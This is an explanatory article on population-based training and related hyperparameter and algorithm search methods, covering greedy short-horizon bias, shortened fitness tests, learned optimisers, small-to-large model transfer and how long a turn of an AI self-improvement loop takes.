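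The score used for selection can differ from the quantity that gradient descent improves. Jaderberg and colleagues selected translation models by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimise directly.

They illustrate the method with two workers and a model that has only two weights, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. The aim is to maximise

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2),$$

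which reaches its highest value, 1.2, when both weights are zero. The workers can measure $Q$, but they can only follow the gradient of a different function,

$$\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2),$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. Both workers start with both weights at 0.9, where $Q = -0.42$. One has the hyperparameters (1, 0), so it shrinks $\theta_0$ and never changes $\theta_1$. The other has (0, 1) and does the opposite. If they train separately, both end up at about $1.2 - 0.9^2 = 0.39$.

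With PBT, the weaker worker copies the stronger one's solution after every four steps and slightly changes its own direction of update, and the pair reaches the optimum. Most of the improvement comes from copying. If the first worker is ahead because it has already shrunk $\theta_0$, the second can copy that solution and shrink $\theta_1$ as well. The resulting model has trained with both sets of hyperparameters in turn, and neither set would have been enough alone.

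### Two hundred rounds in the time of one run

In the translation experiment, 32 workers trained for 400,000 steps each and could copy each other every 2,000 steps, so one training run could include up to 200 rounds of selection. A search that restarted training in every round would need 200 full runs, one after another.

| | PBT | Restart in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of selection | 200 | 200 |
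| Steps per worker | 400,000 | 80 million |
| Steps by all 32 workers | 12.8 million | 2.56 billion |
| Time, if one run takes a day | 1 day | 200 days |

Sharing the cost of one training run among many rounds of selection in this way is a form of amortization. If a full run takes $L$ and contains $T$ rounds, each round takes only $L/T$, so the whole search takes

$$T \times \frac{L}{T} = L$$

instead of $T \times L$, leaving aside the time for scoring and copying. It can't take less than $L$, however, because the final model still needs a full training run.

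A PBT round measures how good a particular model is after another 2,000 steps, or 0.5% of the run, while a full test measures how good a model the hyperparameters produce by the end of training. The 200 short rounds are therefore not equivalent to 200 full tests. By round 150, a model has already trained for 149 rounds, often with other hyperparameters, and its score depends mostly on that history. A bad setting can survive because the model using it happened to be good already.

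PBT also has a different search target, a schedule of hyperparameters that can change throughout training. With just two options per round, there are $2^{200}$ (about $10^{60}$) possible schedules, so no search could test them all in full. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes PBT as bilevel optimisation, in which an inner process trains the weights for a short time and an outer process adjusts the hyperparameters. The outer process makes these adjustments before the results at the end of training are available, which causes the method's main weakness.

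### Results with equal numbers of workers

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with a random hyperparameter search that used the same number of workers and training steps. The table shows the best agent's average score as a percentage of human performance.

| Tasks | Workers | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (15 levels in 3D worlds) | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari (four games) | 80 | 147% | 181% |
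| StarCraft II (six mini-games) | 30 | 36% | 39% |

With equal compute, the gains come from selection during training.

The translation experiment had a tougher baseline, because people had already refined its hyperparameters and learning-rate schedule through extensive manual tuning and Bayesian optimisation. (The learning rate is the step size of gradient descent.) PBT raised the BLEU score on test data only slightly, from 22.30 to 22.65. But in a single run it found a schedule that closely resembled the hand-tuned one, which had taken people many runs to work out. PBT's learning rate started low, jumped a thousandfold and then gradually declined.

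On four DeepMind Lab levels, PBT needed both weight copying and hyperparameter adaptation to beat random search on average. With 20 workers, full PBT averaged 68 and random search 58. Workers that copied only weights averaged 55, and workers that copied and changed only hyperparameters averaged 43. But the results varied widely between levels, and on one level copying only weights did slightly better than the full method.

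The Atari experiments show how much the number of workers matters. The next table gives PBT's average improvement over random search with the same number of workers, calculated from the scores on the four games.

| Workers | Improvement over random search |
|---|---|
| 10 | −1% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 40 | 23% |
| 80 | 29% |

With 10 workers, PBT had no advantage. Increasing the population to 20 made the largest difference, and doubling it to 40 and then 80 added much less. Each setting was repeated only three times, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend 20 to 40 workers and say larger populations tend to do better, with diminishing returns. They suspect that small populations lose variety and get stuck. In each of the two experiments for which they drew a complete family tree, all the final models descended from a single initial model.

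### Settings that help now and settings that help at the end

PBT is greedy because it selects hyperparameters that raise the score by the next comparison, even if others would lead to a better final model. The learning rate is the clearest example. A high rate helps the weights make progress over a long time but makes them jump around good values without settling. Lowering the rate usually improves the score at once but slows later progress.

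Suppose two workers have models with 60% accuracy and 16 rounds left. A high learning rate adds one point per round. Cutting the rate adds four points in the first round, but only 0.1 points per round after that. The best plan is to keep the high rate for 15 rounds and cut it in the last one, which gives 79%. A worker that cuts the rate immediately ends at 65.5%. But after the first round it leads by 64% to 61%, so the other worker copies it and the better plan is lost. A later mutation could raise the rate again, but accuracy would drop at first and selection would probably remove the change. If PBT compared the workers only every five rounds, the high rate would be ahead at the first comparison, by 65% to 64.4%.

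This happens in real training too. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, used PBT with 50 workers to set the learning rate of an image classifier. A standard hand-tuned schedule keeps the rate high for the first third of training, but PBT lowered it almost from the start. New networks trained with the schedules PBT had found reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule. Each round lasted 2,400 steps, or about two passes through the training images, which was far too short to show the benefit of a high rate.

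A greedy search can do worse than no selection. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained 32 agents to control simulated robots and compared them every million steps. After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search on three of five tasks, though only narrowly on one of them. After a billion steps, or about 1,000 rounds, it was behind on four. The table gives the billion-step scores, averaged over the middle half of seven runs. The last column shows their own method, MF-PBT.

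| Task | Random search | PBT | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |

On Walker2D, PBT scored 3,822 after 50 rounds and 3,870 after 1,000, a gain of only 48 points over the last 950 rounds. Random search rose from 3,309 to 7,005 over the same period. Running many generations helps little if each one selects for the wrong thing.

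Doulazmi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and an exploration bonus, choosing these two because greedy selection easily pushes them too low. Other hyperparameters might have caused less trouble. But PBT also fell behind independent training on some tasks when the researchers fixed all hyperparameters and let workers copy only weights, probably because repeated copying fills the population with near-identical agents. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however, copying weights with fixed hyperparameters beat independent training, and tuning made PBT's results worse.

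### Four ways to look further ahead

The simplest remedy is to compare workers less often. Doulazmi and colleagues ran PBT with intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, and most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. At those intervals, a billion-step run has 20 or 40 rounds of selection, compared with 1,000 at the shortest interval. Longer intervals also keep bad models in the population for longer, which slows early progress.

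MF-PBT divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight and gives each group one of the four intervals. When an agent in a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, the faster group can copy that agent's weights and hyperparameters. Slower groups copy only weights from faster ones, because a faster group's hyperparameters may be the result of greedy selection. MF-PBT had the highest score on all five tasks after both 50 million and a billion steps. By the end, it also did at least about as well as PBT with any one of the intervals. Letting slower groups copy hyperparameters too made the results worse.

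Dalibard and Jaderberg try to predict long-term success instead. Their method, FIRE PBT, selects one population for current accuracy, as ordinary PBT does, and a second for weights that would improve fastest under the first population's hyperparameters. Extra workers, called evaluators, test this by training copies of those weights for a while. If a copy overtakes the model it is meant to beat, the first population adopts the copy's weights. The second population can therefore keep a high learning rate without losing to models that have already lowered theirs. More populations can follow the same pattern, each preparing weights for the next.

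With 50 workers, FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5% accuracy on the image task, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. Eighteen of those workers were evaluators, so a large part of the compute went into looking ahead. With 22 workers, the method still reached 76.0%. It assumes that if two models are equally good and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. This seems plausible for learning rates but may not hold for every setting.

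Bayesian versions of PBT choose new hyperparameters by fitting a statistical model to earlier changes in score, rather than by multiplying the old values by random factors. This makes better use of a small population, but the greedy bias remains if the model still predicts short-term gains. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, compared five versions of PBT and found that the Bayesian ones tended to be greedier than the others. Earlier papers had claimed a mathematical guarantee that the Bayesian versions approach the best schedule, but Chebykin and colleagues showed that the guarantee applies only to the greedy schedule. They concluded that no version was best both on tasks where short-term gains help in the long run and on tasks where such gains do harm.

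*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) then introduced IPBT, which adjusts the interval during training. It starts with rounds that each take 1% of the training budget. When progress stalls, it doubles the interval and restarts from partly erased weights, made by multiplying the old weights by 0.2 and adding random noise. Half of the population gets completely new weights instead, in case further training can't fix the old ones. The short rounds produce quick gains early on, and the longer rounds later can favour settings that take more time to improve results.

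The tests of IPBT covered four image-classification and four robot-control tasks, with a population of eight and a total budget of eight training runs. The best fixed interval for the older versions varied greatly between tasks. It was 10% or 33% of the run on Humanoid, which allows only ten or three rounds, and 1% or 3.3% on Hopper. IPBT clearly beat all five older versions when nobody tuned their intervals. It still beat four of them when each used its best of four intervals on every task, although trying all four took four times the compute. The fifth, a Bayesian version with restarts, scored slightly higher than IPBT, but the difference could be due to chance.

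IPBT also beat random search and two other established tuning methods with the same budget. Its performance dropped substantially when Chebykin and colleagues kept its interval constant instead of adjusting it. FIRE PBT did worst in this comparison, probably because eight workers are too few to divide into several useful populations.

All this limits amortization. If a setting's effect takes a tenth of a training run to show, the run has room for about ten informative rounds of selection, even if workers copy each other much more often.

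### Training language models with reinforcement learning

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied PBT to a later stage of language-model training, in which a model learns from automatic checks of its answers. Its main experiments compared eight cooperating learners with eight independent ones. Each learner trained on four GPUs for 66 hours, except on one of the four sets of tasks, where it trained for 90 hours.

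Scores at this stage are noisy, so Xu and colleagues replaced learners less readily than ordinary PBT does. Only a learner in the bottom quarter could change, and only if it was clearly behind the best one. If it was far behind, it copied the weights of a better learner and mixed the two sets of hyperparameters before mutating them. If the gap was smaller, it kept its weights and mutated only its hyperparameters. To avoid favouring learners that had used more compute, they compared each learner with others at the same running time.

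Cooperation raised the population's average performance on all four sets of tasks. The next table gives the percentage of puzzles that models solved in one set, Enigmata, averaged over the last fifth of training. One experiment started from hyperparameters that Xu and colleagues had tuned over several trial runs, and the other from plausible but worse ones.

| Method | Tuned start: average learner | Tuned start: best learner | Poor start: average learner | Poor start: best learner |
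|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 75.4 | 78.0 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Full method | 77.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

With well-tuned hyperparameters, the best cooperating learner was hardly better than the best independent one, so someone who needed only one good model would have gained almost nothing on this task. With poor hyperparameters, independent learners improved at first and then got much worse, while the cooperating ones came close to the results from the tuned start. One 66-hour run thus replaced most of the tuning that would otherwise have taken several runs in sequence. Copying weights produced most of the improvement, as in the two-worker example, and mutation added another six points.

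In the run with the tuned start, learners usually got a new validation score every 0.4 hours, which allows about 165 comparisons each in 66 hours. But the eight learners copied another model only 82 times in total, or about ten times each. The number of possible rounds can therefore be far higher than the number of times selection replaces a model.

Doubling the population from eight learners to 16 raised the highest test score from 79.4% to 81.0%. The larger population tried about 1.8 times as many hyperparameter combinations. However, there was only one run of each size, and the best of 16 learners would usually score higher than the best of eight even without cooperation.

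### A better model or a better algorithm?

PBT produces a trained model and a schedule of hyperparameters. In a search for learning algorithms, the schedule must also work on new models. Chebykin and colleagues tested this by training new networks from scratch with the best schedules from IPBT.

| Task | Original IPBT run | New network with the same schedule |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 92.8 | 93.0 |
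| CIFAR-100 (images) | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Humanoid (robot control) | 9,272 | 6,939 |

For images, the schedules worked just as well when reused, so the search had found a reusable part of a learning algorithm. On Humanoid, the score fell by a quarter. Training in such tasks depends a lot on luck, and part of PBT's success comes from copying the luckiest models, which a schedule can't reproduce. Scores also fell with schedules from a tuning method that doesn't copy weights, so the problem is not specific to PBT. Picking the best of several noisy runs makes the original score overstate how good the schedule is.

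Training with only the final hyperparameters from a run preserves even less of the benefit. Jaderberg and colleagues found that using PBT's final hyperparameters for a whole run did worse than the full method. Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of their eight learners into one fixed set and used it to train new models on Nemotron, another set of reasoning tasks. These models did better than those trained with the original settings but did not match the cooperating learners.

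### What PBT can and cannot search

PBT works best for settings that can change mid-run without making the existing weights useless, such as the learning rate, the batch size, the mix of training data and the strength of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Xu and colleagues also let learners switch between two reinforcement-learning algorithms, GSPO and RLOO, and the population used both throughout the run on Enigmata. In a narrow sense, this is a search over learning algorithms, although people had written both in advance.

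Weight initialisation is much harder to search because it matters directly only at the start of training. A worker can't test a different initialisation halfway through without discarding its progress. Restarting allows a few more attempts, but each restart leaves less time for training.

A completely new learning rule has similar problems. Many rules keep running averages of past gradients, and a new rule may need different ones that take time to build up. The inherited weights may also suit the old rule, so a better rule looks worse for the first few thousand steps. Or a rule may do well only because an earlier one got the model through the difficult early phase of training. A short test from inherited weights therefore doesn't show whether a rule would work from the start. PBT could still find a good order in which to use several rules, but confirming that one works alone takes a full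 run.

Xu and colleagues suggest letting an AI agent decide which models to select and how to mutate them, which could include changing a model's instructions or the software around it. In their first trials, such systems were fragile and depended heavily on the choice of agent and the wording of its prompt. Better agents may make this practical, and would allow much more varied mutations than multiplying a number by 0.8 or 1.2. Changing the instructions or software also leaves the weights usable, which avoids some of the problems of a new learning rule.

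Network architectures pose a different problem, because weights from one architecture generally don't fit into another. Dalibard and Jaderberg described how PBT should handle them as an open question. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) describes one solution, distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one before the new one continues training. At the start of each generation, the search proposes new architectures, partly at random and partly with a statistical model of how well earlier ones did. Distillation is sometimes unstable, so the search starts with more new networks than it needs and drops the worst ones along the way.

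Distillation lets a search change architecture without losing everything the old network has learned, but it uses some of the training budget and needs a procedure suited to the task. Chebykin and colleagues point out that a procedure designed for reinforcement learning can't simply be applied to image classification. Their method of partly erasing the weights worked about as well as distillation on two robot-control tasks, but it requires the architecture to stay the same.

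Changing architectures also leaves time for far fewer rounds. In the 2022 experiments, a generation lasted up to 40 million of the run's 150 million training steps on most tasks, and up to 60 million on some. If every generation ran that long, a run would fit only three or four generations.

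## Shorter fitness tests and what they miss

Population-based training fits many rounds of selection into one training run. A search that trains every candidate from scratch can also fit in more generations by shortening each test, but a shorter test measures something slightly different from the performance that matters.

### How AutoML-Zero tested thousands of programs per second

Real and colleagues combined three shortcuts. The first was proxy tasks, small tests that take little compute and stand in for the performance one cares about. They used a random matrix to compress each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, and each task involved only two kinds of object. Matrices in an evolved program have as many rows and columns as the input has numbers, so multiplying one by a vector takes about 37,000 times as much arithmetic for an input of 3,072 numbers as for one of 16.

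The second shortcut reuses earlier results. Before a full test, the search trained each program for 10 steps, ran it on 10 more examples and turned the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If this matched one of the 100,000 stored fingerprints, the program got the old score. This made the search four times as fast. But two programs can behave alike for 10 steps and differently later, for example if one starts to shrink its step size only after several hundred steps.

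Hurdles, the third shortcut, sped up the search by another factor of five. The search stopped training a program early if its accuracy was below the 75th percentile of the current population. With 1,000 workers, adding hurdles raised the share of searches that beat a neural network from 27% to 53%, although the margins of error overlap. Like a fixed time limit, a hurdle puts programs that learn slowly at a disadvantage.

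The choice of proxy also mattered in Real and colleagues' search for algorithms that work well on photographs. When half the workers used photographs and half used handwritten digits, 27% of searches beat the neural network on photographs, but none did when all the workers used digits.

### Constants that fitted only the small tasks

Some evolved programs failed when Real and colleagues moved them to full-size images. One kind used the length of a vector as its step size, because that length happened to work well on the small tasks. With larger inputs, the length could be quite different, and accuracy could drop dramatically.

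Ordinary constants were easy to tune with a random search that multiplied each one by a factor between 0.001 and 1,000. The best program had three constants and needed only a few hundred trials. When a program calculated a step size from other variables, the search had no constant to adjust for it, so people had to read the code, find the responsible line and replace it with a number that the search could tune. This restored the accuracy but took a lot of time.

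After tuning, the best program also beat the neural network on three other image datasets, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. Its techniques therefore transferred to those datasets, but their settings needed tuning.

The length of the test also affected which techniques evolved. Shrinking step sizes evolved in all 30 searches with short training, but in only three of 30 when training lasted ten times as long.

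### Stopping weak candidates early

Successive halving is a more systematic version of hurdles. As *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes it, the search trains all candidates for the same short time, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left.

Suppose a full test takes 64 hours and the search has 64 candidates. Successive halving could keep the best quarter after one hour, the best quarter of those after four hours, and the best one after 16. This reduces the total compute by 95%, from 4,096 worker-hours to 208. But the winner still trains for 64 hours, so if every candidate has its own worker, the generation takes as long as before and $L$ doesn't change. Successive halving allows more generations in the same time only if candidates would otherwise queue for workers, as in AutoML-Zero, or if the search makes children from candidates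 that haven't finished training.

Random variation in scores causes errors as well. *Hyperband* (2016) analyses a method that runs successive halving with several schedules, in case one drops candidates too early. When scores are noisy, the testing needed to tell two candidates apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. If improvements become half as large late in a search, detecting them takes about four times as much testing.

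Successive halving also leaves workers idle, because it can't promote any candidate until all those at the current stage have finished (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, 2024). ASHA, an asynchronous version from *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018), promotes a candidate as soon as it ranks high enough among the results so far. If ASHA keeps a quarter of the candidates, it can make its first promotion after four results. *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) notes that the promoted candidate may not belong to the true top quarter. In a large population, the best of the first four falls outside the top quarter about 32% of the time. ASHA still outperformed population-based training and three other methods in the 2018 paper's benchmarks.

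### Staged tests and predicted scores

A search can also leave the tests that need the most compute until the end. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), AI agents improved the training program of a small language model. Each version got one training run with a fixed time limit during the search, while the final comparison used an average over several random seeds. AutoML-Zero used small tasks during the search, then new small tasks to choose among the winners of separate searches, and finally full-size images to test the overall winner.

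This saves time because the long test happens only once. A thousand generations of five-minute tests and a final three-day test take about six and a half days. Running the three-day test in every generation would take more than eight years. However, the final test can only reject candidates, so it can't recover a good algorithm that a short test eliminated 500 generations earlier.

Another option is to predict the final score. The search can fit a curve to the first part of a training run and extend it to the end. Or it can train a surrogate, a model that predicts a candidate's score from the results of earlier candidates, as NASBench 301 does for neural networks. This saves some or all of the training, but the prediction is least reliable for candidates that differ from all earlier ones, which may be the ones the search is meant to find.

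Error curves are particularly hard to extrapolate when the learning rate falls towards the end of training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimisers for training language models. Their error curves sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell, so the optimiser with the lowest error halfway through did not always have the lowest error at the end. The paper recommends comparing only finished runs.

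### A learning rate that wins only in short tests

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that short tests systematically favour low learning rates, a problem they call short-horizon bias. The same problem makes population-based training greedy.

Their simplest model is a valley that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Gradient descent sees a slightly wrong position for the lowest point at each step, because it uses only a small sample of the data. If $A$ is the expected squared distance from the true lowest point along one direction, a step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes it to

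$$(1-\alpha h)^2A + (\alpha h\sigma)^2,$$

where $h$ is the curvature in that direction and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The first term is progress and the second is new error from the noise. Each direction adds $hA/2$ to the loss, which training tries to minimise.

This example has one steep direction, with $h = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and initially $A = 1$, and one flat direction, with $h = 0.01$, no noise and initially $A = 400$. The loss starts at 2.5. The next table compares two learning rates.

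| Steps | Loss with $\alpha = 0.1$ | Loss with $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

After 10 steps, the low rate is ahead because it has reduced the error in the steep direction. The high rate keeps jumping around there, but it moves ten times as fast in the flat direction, and by 100 steps it is far ahead. By 1,000 steps it has no more error to reduce in the flat direction, and the jumping puts it behind again. As in the example with population-based training, it's best to start high and finish low. With the high rate for 980 steps and the low rate for the last 20, the loss ends at 0.03. A search with 10-step tests would never reach that loss because it would reject the high rate.

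In experiments with real neural networks, Wu and colleagues found that tests of 100 steps led to learning rates that were too low by several orders of magnitude. In their model, the bias disappears if there is no noise, or if all directions are equally steep and equally noisy. In practice, the size of the bias depends on the task. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports that tuning over whole training runs clearly beat short-horizon tuning on small regression datasets but made much less difference on images of clothing.

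### Persistent evolution strategies

Short-horizon bias is a serious problem for learned optimisers, which are small neural networks that receive gradients and output changes to another model's weights. A learned optimiser has its own parameters, $\theta$, which also need training.

Evolution strategies, a common method for this, add different random noise $\epsilon$ to $\theta$ in each of many copies of the optimiser. Each copy trains a model, and $\theta$ then moves towards the noise that led to low losses. The copies can run in parallel, but each update of $\theta$ requires a whole training run. The usual shortcut is truncation, which updates $\theta$ after every few steps of training. If a run has 1,000 steps, updating after every four gives 250 updates instead of one. But each update is based only on the effect of the noise on the next four steps, so it has a short-horizon bias.

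Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to remove this bias while keeping the short pieces. Every copy continues its own training run from one piece to the next. It draws new noise for each piece and keeps a running total of all its noise so far,

$$\xi_t = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \dots + \epsilon_t.$$

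With $N$ copies, the estimated gradient after piece $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_t^{(i)}L_t^{(i)},$$

where $L_t^{(i)}$ is copy $i$'s loss in that piece and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Ordinary truncation would use only the latest noise, $\epsilon_t$, in place of the total. The loss in the 50th piece also depends on how the optimiser behaved in the first 49, and the running total takes this into account. If some of the earlier noise had no effect on the loss, it averages out over many copies.

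The correction has two drawbacks. The estimates can become noisier as the number of pieces grows, so the search may need more copies. Each run has also gone through its earlier pieces with older versions of $\theta$, which introduces an error that small updates keep small.

Vicol and colleagues tested the method on runs of 1,000 steps, split into pieces of four steps. It produced better learned optimisers than ordinary truncation, and the results varied less between attempts. When they tuned a learning-rate schedule for runs of 5,000 steps, ordinary truncation led to a poor schedule, while their method found a good one with pieces of only 10 steps. But the method needs numbers that it can change slightly in every piece, so it can't correct a short test of a program that was changed by deleting a line.

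### What VeLO cost to train

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a learned optimiser at Google without truncation. They trained every model to the end before using its result, which took much more compute per update but let them select for the final loss. They saved time by using small models, choosing quick tasks more often and starting with short training runs.

The training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips. It used about 4,000 chip-months, or more than 300 years on a single chip. Each update combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks.

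On 83 small test tasks, VeLO always trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. It did worse on tasks unlike those it had trained on, falling behind tuned optimisers on runs that approached or exceeded 200,000 steps and on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Very few of its training tasks had even 5% of that many parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned older optimiser. Full-length tests had removed the bias from truncation, but the training tasks were still too small.

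*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO also needs the length of a training run in advance. Continuing a finished run often gives poor results.

### When a shorter test stops paying

To consider how much a search should shorten its tests, suppose each halving doubles the number of generations that can run in the available time. Suppose also that the correlation between test results and the candidates' true ranking is 0.9 for a full-length test, 0.6 for a half-length test and 0.3 for a quarter-length test.

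In the simple model from earlier, where half of all mutations help, the best of 100 candidates is 2.51σ better than its parent. If the search selects by a score that has correlation $r$ with true fitness, the expected gain is only $r$ times as large. (This treats $r$ as an ordinary correlation between normally distributed values.)

| Test | Generations | Correlation | Gain per generation | Total gain |
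|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 100 | 0.9 | 2.26σ | 226σ |
| Half length | 200 | 0.6 | 1.51σ | 301σ |
| Quarter length | 400 | 0.3 | 0.75σ | 301σ |

The first halving raises the total gain by a third, and the second adds nothing. In this model, halving the test raises the total gain as long as more than half of the correlation remains.

Shortening the test stops helping sooner if part of each generation takes a fixed time. Suppose a full test takes an hour and writing new candidates takes another five minutes. In the time that 100 generations take with the full test, the search gains 280σ with the half-length test but only 245σ with the quarter-length test.

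Harmful mutations make accurate tests even more important. If the average mutation lowers fitness by 2σ, the top scorer of 100 is on average 0.26σ better than its parent with the full test, but 0.49σ worse with the half-length test. A search that always adopted the top scorer would lose fitness with the half-length test, so even the first halving would be a mistake.

Extra workers can help if the short test's errors are random. Ten parallel repeats of the quarter-length test, with different random seeds, would raise its correlation from 0.3 to 0.71 without taking any longer. This would more than double the gain per generation, whereas using the same workers to test 1,000 candidates once each would raise the gain by only 29%. More machines can therefore allow more generations by making short tests reliable enough to use. But repeats don't remove short-horizon bias, because every repeat has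 the same bias.

A test can sometimes become more accurate without becoming longer. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small language models to rank mixtures of training data for larger ones. Using much lower learning rates than standard raised the rank correlation from below 0.75 to above 0.92.

### Do gains in small models last in large ones?

For language models, the most important shortcut is to test on a small model. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five sets of hyperparameters on models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two rankings differed only by one swap of neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.90. Two random rankings would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. However, some high learning rates that worked well on the small model made the large one overfit, or learn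 its training examples too closely.

Optimisers that do well on small models have a mixed record on larger ones. In the 2025 comparison of 11 optimisers, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that Muon, one of the best on small models, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They also found that many earlier claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW.

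In one benchmark, Lion, the optimiser that Google found by evolutionary search, fell further behind AdamW as models grew, although it was never more than 5% slower at the sizes tested. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that Lion scaled poorly. Both results are less favourable to Lion than those reported by the team that discovered it. But the benchmarks disagree about some other optimisers, including Muon, probably because they used different batch sizes and tuning methods.

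More recent work suggests that part of the shrinking gain comes from settings that don't suit larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. With this change, Muon kept a speedup of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters, and the best learning rate varied much less with model size. Muon with Hyperball still beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, although both used hand-chosen hyperparameters. Hyperball starts slightly worse than the standard method and overtakes it as the learning rate falls, so a search that stopped weak candidates early might have discarded it.

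*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) also attributes consistent gains to adjusting hyperparameters correctly for larger models. *GradPower* (2025) reports a small change to AdamW whose benefit stayed about the same in models from 66 million to 2 billion parameters. As with AutoML-Zero, a technique can transfer even when its settings need to change.

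The largest improvements in language models are harder to judge from small tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training compute various innovations save. Most saved about the same proportion at every size tested, so small tests would have ranked them correctly. But the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had a larger advantage over the older LSTM at larger scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

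Gundlach and colleagues estimate that innovations since 2012 reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of about 3,360 at the compute levels of 2023, but by less than 100 at small scale. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, whose benefits both depend on size, account for 88% of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale. These estimates are uncertain because they are extrapolated from experiments whose largest model had only 29 million parameters.

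A small test would still have picked the Transformer, since it was already well ahead. The balance between model size and data is a clearer example of small tests being misleading. An influential 2020 study recommended too little data for large models, partly because the models it tested were too small. At those sizes, its recommended balance worked about as well as the one recommended later, and it was worse only at larger sizes.

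Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A search using only small models would reject these algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that an AI system improving itself with a fixed amount of compute might instead find algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs.

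## How long one turn of a self-improvement loop takes

In a self-improvement loop, AI systems find better learning algorithms, those algorithms produce better AI systems, and the new systems search again. One full pass is a turn. A search on small models can find a better learning algorithm within days, but if a language model writes the search's proposals, the search keeps using the same model until someone trains a new one with the better algorithm.

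### The stages of a turn

A turn has five stages, and each needs results from the one before. The durations in this table are invented to show how a loop can be slow even when the search within it is fast.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Propose changes (500 rounds of 5 minutes) | 1.7 days |
| Test them on small models (500 rounds of 5 minutes) | 1.7 days |
| Test the best changes at larger scale | 14 days |
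| Train a new model with them | 90 days |
| Check the new model and put it to work on the next search | 20 days |
| Whole turn | about 127 days |

The first two stages alternate for 500 generations, which takes three and a half days. Making both stages ten times as fast would shorten the turn by three days, or 2.5%. The search could instead run more generations in the same time and might find better changes, but the model that writes the proposals would still improve only about three times a year.

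Some changes skip stages of the loop. Better tools for an AI agent need no training run, and engineers can often add faster code to a run that has already started. But a new architecture usually requires training a new model.

A company can also overlap turns, for example by starting a new training run every month. New models then arrive monthly, but each discovery still takes about four months to reach the search, and the simultaneous runs have to share the chips.

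### Why a training run has a minimum duration

Training a model consists of many steps. Each step calculates a gradient from a batch of examples and uses it to change the weights, and the next step needs the changed weights. If a run uses $D$ tokens in batches of $B$ tokens, and one step takes time $t$, then

$$\text{training time} = \frac{D}{B} \times t.$$

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes three language models trained on old Polish texts, each for 51,038 steps on the same GPU. The smallest, with 47 million parameters, took 1.3 seconds per step and 18.4 hours in total. The largest, with 349 million, took 6.5 seconds per step and 92.6 hours in total. More GPUs could have shortened each step, but each run would still have had 51,038 steps.

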